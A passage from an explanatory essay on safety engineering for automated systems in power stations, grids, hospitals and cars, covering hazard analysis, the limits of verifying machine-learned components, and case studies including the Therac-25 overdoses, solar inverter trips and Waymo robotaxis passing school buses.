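# Safety engineering for automated decision systems in power stations, electricity grids, hospitals and cars

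## What automated systems decide in physical settings, and what safety engineering is

Safety engineering is the branch of engineering aimed at preventing machines from injuring people, wrecking property or damaging the environment. It developed around aircraft, railways, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and its record in some of these fields is very good. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calculates from airline figures that, at the 2022 accident rate, a person who took one commercial jet flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

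Software now makes up much of what safety engineers have to examine. An automated decision system is software that chooses or recommends actions affecting physical equipment or patients. Programmers wrote the older systems rule by rule. Many newer ones contain machine-learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of a written specification. The methods that engineers developed for hardware and hand-written code are poorly suited to these components.

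### The control loop in four settings

Nearly every such system is part of a control loop. A sensor measures a physical process, software compares the reading with a target and picks an action, and an actuator (a motor, a valve, a breaker, a brake) carries it out. The process changes, and the sensor measures it again. An error can occur at any point, and a wrong action also alters the next measurement.

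In a nuclear power station, detectors near the core count neutrons, a controller compares the reactor's power with the level operators want, and motors move neutron-absorbing control rods in or out. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reported that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. A fixed formula can run this kind of control loop without machine learning.

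On an electricity grid, generation has to match demand from second to second, and the frequency of the alternating current (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) shows how closely they match. When the frequency falls, a dispatch computer sends power stations new output targets every few seconds. Protection relays act much faster. A relay that detects the current surge of a short circuit can open a breaker within about a tenth of a second, before anyone in the control room could read the alarm.

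A closed-loop insulin pump, such as one running Tandem's Control-IQ software, does part of the pancreas's work for a person with type 1 diabetes. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts how the level will change, and the pump raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. A driverless taxi, such as Waymo's, collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder). Many times a second, its software classifies nearby objects, predicts their paths, and steers or brakes.

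Of these four, only the car depends on machine learning. Conventional control theory is enough for control rods, circuit breakers and insulin doses, but a car has to recognize pedestrians in camera images, and nobody has managed to write down rules for doing that.

### Advice, action, and how far machine learning has come

Some automated decision systems act directly, while others advise a person who then acts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning, says that systems that only make recommendations have relatively limited potential for harm, while systems in direct control can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. Advice can still hurt people. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of medical software that suggests an unsafe radiation treatment to a physician. The physician's check protects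 the patient, but a system whose advice people follow without checking is effectively in direct control.

American nuclear plants have so far used language models (systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary prose) almost entirely in advisory roles. Diablo Canyon, a Californian plant, used one to manage and index more than two billion pages of technical documents, and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International traces the industry's shared assistant, NIVA, to that project. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), the company Atomic Canyon and three industry groups prepared to open NIVA to the whole fleet in August 2026. *IEEE Spectrum*, excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations and that most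 had accepted.

They accepted a kind of search engine. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, one part of NIVA answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides and technical reports, and another deals with operating experience. The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* reports that Southern Nuclear, a plant operator, has run a language-model agent (software that can take several steps on its own toward a task) for the same sort of lookup since June 2025. These tools can still mislead a maintenance crew, so NIVA's troubleshooting suggestions are to carry citations that let engineers check the plant's original records before they touch anything.

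The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) reports that in January 2025 a researcher named Zhao did not expect the industry to let AI "take control" of reactors. That still looks right for commercial plants, but POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* describes a project at Idaho National Laboratory to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

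Live monitoring falls between document search and control. Participants in an OECD project on AI for live monitoring wanted several layers of defence for high-stakes decisions, such as fixed rules or physics models that corroborate the AI's output, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

American nuclear regulation leaves more room for automated decisions than one might expect. The Southwest Research Institute reviewed the regulator's guides and found 71 with potential gaps concerning AI. Many of the gaps arise because a guide assumes that a human will perform some action, but according to Nuclear Engineering International, most of the underlying regulations require only that a person or a system complete it. There are firm exceptions, such as the requirement that models of the emergency core cooling system be based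 on physics.

The best guide for grids and other utilities is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. According to the agencies, predictive machine-learning models are used mostly in the layers close to the equipment. Some local controllers already run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state, and vendors' devices include models that predict grid frequency. Language models are used mostly in the business networks above. The agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

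The agencies list established and potential uses together, so their list shows where learned models fit but not how widely they are used. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) go further and argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid and that adoption is outpacing the safeguards. They may well be right, but their claim is about a trend and doesn't establish that neural networks now open circuit breakers.

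The National Academies committee found that machine learning in hospitals' surgical robots mostly handles one part of a procedure: identifying organs, tracking instruments, recognising which phase an operation has reached, or performing a single skill such as suturing a cut. Researchers have automatically steered needles through the tissue of a live pig, but learned control of a whole operation is still a research goal.

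Learned components have taken over more of the control loop in cars than in the other settings. Engineers rate a car's automation on the SAE scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed under certain conditions while the driver stays engaged. At Level 3, the driver may disengage but must take over on request. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the car needs no driver as long as it stays inside a predefined domain. According to the National Academies committee, most cars on the road at the end of 2024 were at Level 3 or below.

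### The vocabulary of safety

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm in unfavourable surroundings. *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along the pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. This is a hazard even if the pavement is empty and nobody gets hurt. Engineers try to prevent hazards rather than wait for accidents, because they can control the robot's design but not who walks past it.

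Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. This allows a reactor meltdown, which is very rare but catastrophic, to be compared on one scale with a car crash, which is common but usually much less severe. No machine is free of risk, so "safe" means that the risk is below the level society tolerates.

A safety function is an action that brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard arises. The classic example is tripping a nuclear reactor, which drives in the control rods and stops the chain reaction. A safe state is a condition that the system can enter and hold without causing harm. Switching the system off is sometimes nearly enough to reach one, but a tripped reactor still needs cooling because its fuel keeps giving off heat. A car can stop safely at the roadside but not on a railway crossing. An insulin pump that stops delivery protects its wearer from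 low blood sugar for a while, but after some hours the lack of insulin becomes dangerous. Shutting down a whole grid is never safe, because a blackout is the accident its operators want to prevent. The best they can do is cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest.

The operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant and permitted to work, such as certain streets in certain weather. The National Academies committee uses a similar term for the conditions that a learned component's training data cover. The two sets of conditions should match, but this is not guaranteed. For example, a permit can allow a car to drive in snow even though its training data included very few examples of snow.

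Safety and reliability are different properties, though people often confuse them. A part is reliable if it rarely fails to perform as specified. *Safety* illustrates the difference with an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve that lets gas out makes the tank safer even if its walls are thinner. A system can also cause an accident when every part works exactly as specified, because of how the parts interact or because someone ran the system outside its specified conditions. The distinction is less sharp where stopping is itself harmful, as with a grid or a hospital ventilator, because continuing to run is then a large part of being safe.

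CISA and its partners define security in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and reserve "safety" for physical harm. A thief who copies a hospital's patient records breaches security but injures nobody. Safety can also fail without an intruder, for example when a worn valve injures someone. Security and safety overlap when an attacker manipulates a model or its data to get past a safety measure, so a safety assessment that ignores attackers is incomplete.

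### The usual steps of an assessment

Functional safety assessment is the systematic examination of how a system could fail and of what keeps those failures from doing harm. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from which several industries have derived their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Details vary from one to the next, but the usual order of work is this:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and its operating domain.
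2. Identify the hazards and trace what could cause each one.
3. Estimate the risk of each hazard and compare it with the tolerable level.
4. Specify safety functions that close the difference, and set how rarely each may fail (its safety integrity level).
5. Design and build the system with those functions in it.
6. Verify that it meets the specification, and validate that it does its job in realistic conditions.
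7. Collect the argument and the evidence in a safety case, then monitor the system in use and return to the earlier steps when something changes.

The order affects cost as well as safety, because an error found late in development is far more expensive to correct than one found in the requirements.

These steps deal chiefly with faults, meaning broken parts or programming mistakes. A second road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs when everything works as intended but the situation exceeds what the system can do. For example, a camera may work perfectly while its software fails to recognise an overturned lorry because it has never processed an image of one. The standard also covers many of the problems that machine learning introduces.

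### What machine learning does to those steps

The National Academies convened their committee to set a research agenda for this problem. It concentrated on physical systems such as automated vehicles, health-care robots and the power grid, and left out purely digital ones such as chatbots. Its main finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and very little contact with each other. The committee also gave technical reasons why the usual assessment is difficult to apply to these systems.

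The first problem is that learned systems are harder to verify. An engineer can check a hand-written relay program against a written specification, which might require the relay to open the breaker whenever the current stays above some limit for a set number of milliseconds. A pedestrian detector has no such document. Its training examples serve as its specification, so any situation missing from the examples is also missing from the specification. The committee therefore wants engineers to specify how much data is needed and along which dimensions it has to vary. An inspector can't make up for a gap in the data by reading the finished network, because nobody can yet find missing coverage among millions or billions of numerical parameters.

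Learned components also make errors at a statistical rate. The committee reported that the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, was 97.0 percent correct. It compared this with an error rate of one in a billion, which it called a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times as high. The comparison is rough, because most misread images do no harm and the one-in-a-billion figure suits an aircraft's flight controls far better than a traffic light. But a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and a classifier that misread 3 percent of them would make about 1,080 errors. If only one error in a thousand mattered, there would still be about one an hour. The committee concluded that machine learning alone cannot close a gap of this size.

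Automated systems can also fail when conditions are new to them. The committee's example comes from drone racing, where a controller trained by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track a little, the human pilots won easily. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that what a component meets in use differs from the data it learned from. Amodei and colleagues wrote that most learned systems are guaranteed to perform well only if training and use look identical, a condition that is rare in practice and hard to check. Distribution shift is dangerous because the system may give no warning. A relay with a broken sensor can often report a fault, but a classifier that meets something unfamiliar may return a confident wrong answer, and it is difficult to tell with existing methods whether an input lies within what the training data covered.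 An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Researchers got one well-known network to label a school bus an ostrich by making changes too slight for a human eye to notice.

Learned components can still be used in these systems. Engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable parts, and both the committee and *Safety* recommend treating a learned model as another unreliable part, with other sensors or independent safeguards around it. Engineers then have to show that the whole system is safe, not just the model, and a better benchmark score is not enough to show this.

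### "Ad hoc fixes" and a "unified approach"

An ad hoc fix is a change aimed at one observed failure, made without re-examining the hazards of the whole system. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues ended their paper by granting that people had dealt with many safety problems of the day through "ad hoc fixes or case-by-case rules". They believed, however, that the trend towards "end-to-end, fully autonomous systems" pointed to "the need for a unified approach". The uses they had in mind included machine learning in control of industrial processes and health-related systems.

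The paper does not explain what "unified" would involve, and the word can have at least three meanings. It can mean a single method, so that a pump maker and a grid operator look for hazards and argue for safety in the same way, even though their hazards have little in common. This meaning is closest to the paper's own approach. The paper suggests, for instance, that unwanted side effects are alike across very different tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so a solution for one task might work for another. IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it are already a partial version of such a method for conventional electronics and software.

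It can also mean one set of minimum duties for every developer, such as analysing hazards and submitting to outside examination before release, while each industry keeps its own techniques and thresholds.

It can also mean one law, with the same text for reactors, grids, hospitals and cars. That is the most demanding reading, and whether a single law works better than sector-specific laws is a separate dispute. A country could adopt the shared method or the shared duties without changing its nuclear, medical and road regulators.

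## Why fixing failures one at a time does not make a system safe

An accident shows engineers one way a system can hurt someone, and an ad hoc fix prevents only that one, so the same hazard can still arise in other ways. If the machine had no safeguard to catch faults before the accident, it still has none after the fix. The engineers may also have blamed the wrong part or introduced a new fault during the repair.

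Repairs are still worth making, but the claim is that even a long history of them is weak evidence of safety. If that is right, the same kind of harm should keep recurring after each repair, caused by different faults. This happened with a radiotherapy machine in the 1980s and with solar power plants after 2016, and it may be happening now with driverless taxis.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

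The Therac-25 had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the patient's skin. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times as strong hit a metal target, and a filter evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main hazard was the strong beam coming on with the turntable in the wrong position. On the previous model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically block an unsafe combination) guarded against this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet gave the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy as one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

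After the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave its first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers told him it couldn't. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 paused five times during one treatment and displayed "no dose" each time. The operator kept pressing the key to proceed, as operators routinely did. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

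AECL could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected one of three small switches that reported the turntable's position, so they changed the design to tolerate the failure of any one switch. They told hospitals that this had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", but admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they could not be sure of the cause. The Canadian radiation regulator and a consultant to the Hamilton clinic both wanted a position sensor independent of the computer, but AECL did not install one at that stage.

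The switch repair then made the next accident harder to recognise. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a Therac-25 with the new switch design. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They also asked AECL, which replied that the machine could not have caused the injury. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had believed this because of the claimed improvement.

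Two patients in Tyler, Texas, died from overdoses in March and April 1986. Both times, the operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software checked for edits only during the first part of that time. A fast correction could therefore move the turntable to the electron position while other settings stayed at their X-ray values. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the first Tyler accident either, and the hospital put the machine back into service four days before the second. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out with the operator that typing speed triggered the error, and practised until he could produce it at will.

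AECL first sent hospitals a letter telling them to pull the cap off the up-arrow key and disable its contacts, for instance with electrical tape. It also corrected the timing error and began negotiating a wider plan of changes with the FDA. Before those changes reached the hospitals, a different fault, in a counter, gave another patient at Yakima an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The software added one to the counter on every pass and checked the turntable only if the result was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, which can hold nothing above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The overdose happened because the operator pressed "set" during one of those passes.

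The Tyler and Yakima faults had nothing in common except the hazard they led to. Leveson and Turner could not establish what caused the first three overdoses, so only two software faults are proven across the six accidents. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the 1987 accident if the hospital had already had them. He may have been right, but correcting the typing error could not have prevented it. A circuit in the same plan, which shut off the beam after one excessive pulse regardless of the cause, is more likely to have done so.

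In February 1987, an FDA director wrote that he expected AECL's plan to fix the Tyler problem but was not reasonably confident about the system as a whole. American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. AECL did a new safety analysis that year and found four potentially hazardous subsystems that the fourth revision of the plan did not cover. The final version of the plan added independent hardware protection. The FDA's reviewers still could not promise that every software fault was gone, but they were confident that the added safeguards would prevent another catastrophe.

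The Therac-20 is close to a controlled experiment because its software contained the same typing fault as the Therac-25's, but its independent circuits kept the beam off. The fault was only a nuisance. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use the machine kept blowing fuses and tripping breakers, sometimes three times a week, and nobody knew why until after the Tyler deaths. Leveson and Turner wrote that "there is always another software bug" and warned against assuming that removing one error prevents future accidents.

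### Solar inverters on the American grid

A solar panel produces direct current. An inverter, an electronic converter controlled by software, turns it into alternating current in step with the grid. If lightning or smoke causes a short circuit on a power line, protection relays normally clear it within a fraction of a second. During that time, nearby inverters are supposed to stay connected and keep supplying power, which is called "ride-through".

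In August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a series of short circuits, and after one of them the grid lost about 1,200 megawatts of solar power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated with its western regional body and found that many inverters had misread a distorted voltage wave as a collapse in frequency and disconnected almost instantly, although the grid's actual frequency had barely moved. The remedy was to make inverters wait and measure for longer before disconnecting.

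That repair worked. In October 2017, another Californian wildfire, Canyon 2, caused the loss of about 900 megawatts of solar power, and the frequency error played no part. Some inverters stopped supplying current because the voltage was too low, and others tripped on a voltage spike lasting less than one cycle. Low voltage had already caused part of the 2016 loss, but the frequency error had been more conspicuous.

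In May 2021, a short circuit near Odessa, Texas, led to the loss of about 1,100 megawatts of solar power. In June 2022, another short circuit in the same area led to the loss of about 1,700 megawatts of solar power, or roughly 2,500 megawatts including conventional plants. NERC's investigators found several causes, including overvoltage, overcurrent and inverters losing synchronization with the grid. The losses were larger in 2022 partly because Texas had added solar capacity. Some plants tripped in both years, so unfinished repairs contributed, along with new faults.

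NERC eventually concluded that fixing individual causes was not enough. Its existing standard, PRC-024, dealt mainly with the settings at which protective equipment could disconnect a plant. An owner could comply with it and still lose the plant's output because of some other function inside the inverter. The federal energy regulator ordered new standards in 2023 and approved a general ride-through standard, PRC-029, in 2025. The new standard requires a plant to stay connected and keep performing while voltage and frequency remain within set limits. An owner who has fixed the frequency error still violates the standard if a voltage spike within those limits disconnects the plant.

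The standard gives owners a reason to look for the next cause of failure before a short circuit reveals it, though it doesn't identify what that cause will be. It also exempts some older plants whose hardware cannot comply, so its benefits will arrive gradually.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating a driverless Waymo taxi that had stopped for a school bus, then steered around its front and along its side, close to students who were getting off.

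Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files for a recall. Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The feature had caused no trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could now treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

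Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September and found the cause in October. On 30 October, a safety committee approved a special software change, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had it, which is fast for a repair of this kind. Waymo decided on a formal recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued, and Austin's school district had counted 19 by 20 November. The district said five of them came after Waymo had told it the software was updated, The Washington Times reported, though some of those may have happened during the rollout. By January, Waymo had received at least four violations since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus, then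 drove past it after a remote helper wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo's cars could therefore pass a stopped bus for reasons other than the one described in its recall.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy in a Waymo recall was adequate. The regulator wrote in its filing that "a majority of the incidents occurred after the November 17, 2025 remedy date". Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

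A query is not a finding, and "a majority" is weaker evidence than it seems. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Most incidents could fall in the longer period even if the cars had become much safer. The filing gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of bus encounters, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, since the months without citations include the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to report the car.

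Waymo also defends itself by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its safety chief said the update had brought performance to "a level better than human drivers", as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). That may be true, and human drivers passed the same bus in the Austin incident in January. But Waymo could outperform the average driver and still not know why its cars pass school buses.

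The Austin district had instead asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but a district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused. This restriction would have protected against every cause of the failures, including those nobody had found, but Waymo would have lost several hours of service a day.

Waymo did take that approach on freeways in 2026, when its cars had trouble with construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it could identify the causes, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026). In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo issued another recall over closed lanes (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, The Straits Times). Some of those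 incidents may have happened before the June update, so this is so far only a possible second example.

### How many faults remain

*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, by Bishop and Bloomfield, gives a short mathematical argument for expecting the pattern even when every repair is perfect. The cases might still simply be examples of bad luck or bad engineering.

Suppose a program contains N faults. Fault number i causes failures at an average rate of λᵢ per hour, and engineers remove it perfectly the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after t hours of use is exp(−λᵢ·t). Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that time is its own rate multiplied by its chance of survival. Adding up all the faults gives:

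expected failure rate at time t = Σ λᵢ·exp(−λᵢ·t)

Take a million hours of use. A fault that strikes once in 10,000 hours has almost certainly appeared and gone. One that strikes once in a billion hours is almost certainly still present, but it contributes very little. The awkward ones are in the middle. A fault with a rate of one in a million hours has a 37 percent chance of having survived, and it is frequent enough to matter. Calculus confirms that a fault contributes most when λ equals 1/t, and that its contribution is then 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, so N faults together cannot exceed:

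N / (e·t)

With 1,000 faults and a million hours of use, the limit is 1,000 divided by 2,718,000, or about 0.00037 failures an hour. That is one failure every 2,700 hours, or every 16 weeks of continuous running, after 114 machine-years in which every repair worked. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion hours, the engineers would need about 370 billion hours of use.

A larger fleet accumulates operating hours faster, but it also has more machines that can fail, and the two effects cancel. If 3,000 cars run around the clock for a year and share every repair immediately, the limit for the whole fleet is about one failure a day. The limit would be the same for 30,000 cars.

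This limit is a worst case, and it counts every failure, including harmless ones. A program reaches the limit only if all its faults have the same rate, 1/t. For faults whose rates are spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) over five orders of magnitude, Bishop and Bloomfield calculated a result about four times better. They also tested the limit on a set of experimental programs with 31 known faults, and most of the observed times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum.

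Real software faults seem to vary enormously in how often they cause failures. Edward Adams of IBM, in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), examined failure records from nine large software products. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure on a single machine only once in 5,000 years or more, on average. Only around 2 percent would show up on average within 50 years. Repairing one of the rare faults does almost nothing for a single customer, and the repair can itself go wrong. But with 10,000 machines in use, a 5,000-year fault will cause a failure somewhere about every six months, and there may be hundreds of such faults. A later paper by Bishop and Bloomfield, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, supports this general pattern. It cites earlier research suggesting that fault rates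 follow a log-normal distribution, with many rare faults and a few common ones.

If a correction introduces a new fault, the formula's limit applies to that fault too, counted from the day of the correction. An occasional botched repair therefore matters little in the long run, which supports patient debugging. This is less reassuring when a developer issues new software every few weeks, because the newest faults have never been in operation for long.

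Misdiagnosis is worse, because if each fault has to cause d failures before engineers identify it, the limit is d times as high. The switch repair at Hamilton is probably an example. An FDA official thought the counter fault had also caused the Hamilton overdose. If so, the fault stayed in the machines for another 18 months while AECL believed it had solved the problem.

### Retraining and interaction

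All of this assumes that removing one fault does not affect the others. That is roughly true of a small change to hand-written code. For example, changing a few lines that read a switch does not normally affect how the program reads the keyboard.

Training a neural network adjusts a shared set of numerical parameters, which the network uses to recognise lorries, cyclists and school buses alike. Retraining it on pictures of overturned lorries can therefore also change its answers to pictures of cyclists. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In the extreme form, called catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Milder losses are easy to miss because the overall score can still improve. For example, a detector that made 300 errors on a test might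 make only 250 after retraining, but 60 of those 250 might be on images it used to get right.

Engineers should rerun all the cases that earlier fixes were meant to solve. This checks that the recorded cases still work, but not that a fix for one school bus also works for other buses, on other streets and in other light. After retraining, the old version's hours on the road are weaker evidence about the new version, so t in the formula goes at least part of the way back to zero. The formula also applies only to a countable number of faults. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that with infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and correction would not reduce the failure rate at all. A car that meets an endless variety of slightly strange scenes may be closer to that extreme than a radiotherapy machine is.

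Waymo described its August change only as a new method of prediction, so it may or may not have involved retraining. Either way, the change clearly shows how testing features separately can miss a danger. The feature that kept cars out of the way of buses had not changed, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate. Each could have passed its own tests, because the dangerous behaviour appeared only when the two worked together on a car waiting behind a stop arm. A system with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of features, and nobody will test them all in every kind of traffic.

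Repairing parts helps even less when every part works as specified. Leveson and Turner thought most computer-related accidents happened this way, because of flawed requirements, such as ones that left out a situation nobody had thought of. They considered the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors were involved. They also warned that code with a good record in one machine can be dangerous in another.

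### The reply from aviation

The best argument for fixing failures one at a time is that airlines became very safe by learning from crashes. Investigators recovered the wreckage, found the cause, and got manufacturers and airlines to make changes.

Part of the reply is correct. Aircraft types stay in service for decades, airlines fly them millions of times under fairly similar conditions, and manufacturers change them slowly. These conditions are close to those under which the formula predicts steady improvement. Car software that is updated every month and runs on streets that change every day does not meet them.

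But aviation's investigators also tended to fix much more than the part that had failed. In 1996, a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 off New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators never established with certainty what ignited the vapour, so a remedy that depended on finding the spark might never have come. American regulators tightened the rules on ignition sources, and in 2008 they also required airlines and manufacturers to make the vapour in certain tanks less flammable. This followed the same idea as the Therac-25's pulse circuit, since it made an explosion less likely whatever the source of the spark.

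Aviation has also tried the narrower approach, with fatal results. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A flight-control program, MCAS, had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a bad reading from a single sensor. Within about ten days, Boeing and the US aviation regulator had sent airlines instructions on how pilots should respond, and airlines kept flying the 737 MAX. In March 2019, a second one crashed in Ethiopia after MCAS again acted on a bad reading, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. Before it returned to service, Boeing had to make the software compare two sensors and limit how far MCAS could move the tail. The wider review also led to other changes, including to wiring that had played no part in either crash.

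Aviation's safety record is good evidence that learning from accidents works, provided engineers review the whole design after each one. But a great many people died in those accidents, so relying on accidents to reveal hazards is a poor plan for a new technology when other methods can find some of them first.

Leveson and Turner found the better practice written into US Air Force requirements. Companies building space systems for the Air Force had to report each system's hazards and every safety-related failure in testing. They also had to address failures in earlier missions and in other systems with similar hardware, and update the report whenever a design change affected safety. Leveson and Turner thought the full programme impractical for commercial products, but suggested that governments could require manufacturers to give users similar information. The hospitals using the Therac-25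 received no such information. After the first overdose at Tyler, according to the hospital's physicist, AECL's staff told him that they knew of no other accidents.

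## Identifying hazards and setting how safe is safe enough

Engineers have three main ways of looking for hazards. They can ask what happens if each part breaks, work back from a possible accident to its causes, or ask when each command a controller gives would be dangerous. Large projects often combine these methods because each tends to miss hazards that the others find.

### From part to effect, and from accident to cause

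In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts build a table listing every component, every way it can fail, what each failure does to the rest of the system, and how severe the result is. They usually add how likely each failure is and how easily someone would notice it. One row for an insulin pump might read: motor stalls, no insulin flows, glucose rises over several hours, severe, alarm sounds when the motor draws too much current.

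An FMEA is good at finding a single failure that has no backup, but poor at finding combinations of failures. A machine with 200 components that can each fail in three ways needs 600 rows, one for each failure. Analysts don't add a row for every pair of failures because there are nearly 180,000 pairs.

Fault tree analysis works backward from one accident or hazard, which analysts put at the top of the tree. They ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause those causes, until they reach events whose probability they can estimate. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to cause the event above. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For two independent events, the probability is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is very close to p₁ + p₂ when both are small.

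The main hazard of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine was the strong beam coming on with the turntable in the wrong position. The figures that follow are invented. If the software ordered this combination once in 10,000 treatments, and an independent interlock failed to block it once in 1,000 attempts, the AND gate in the fault tree would give a probability of one in 10 million per treatment. If a damaged cable could also mislead the software and disable the interlock together, once in a million treatments, this common-cause failure would enter the tree through an OR gate and raise the total to 1.1 in a million. The hazard would then be eleven times as likely, and the cable would account for about 90 percent of it.

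A fault tree's result covers only the causes its analysts included. AECL's 1983 fault tree for the Therac-25, which produced the figure of one in 100 billion, left out programming errors. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a later example from aviation. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

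Both methods also assume that accidents begin with something failing. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed with every part working. Its leg sensors normally gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. An FMEA would have had no row for this because no component had failed.

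### STPA on an insulin pump

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method the handbook teaches, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts using it look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything is broken.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to an experimental insulin pump whose algorithm would learn doses by trial and error. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) used the same theory to write safety rules for pumps with conventional software. Together, the two papers contain most of the material needed for a worked example.

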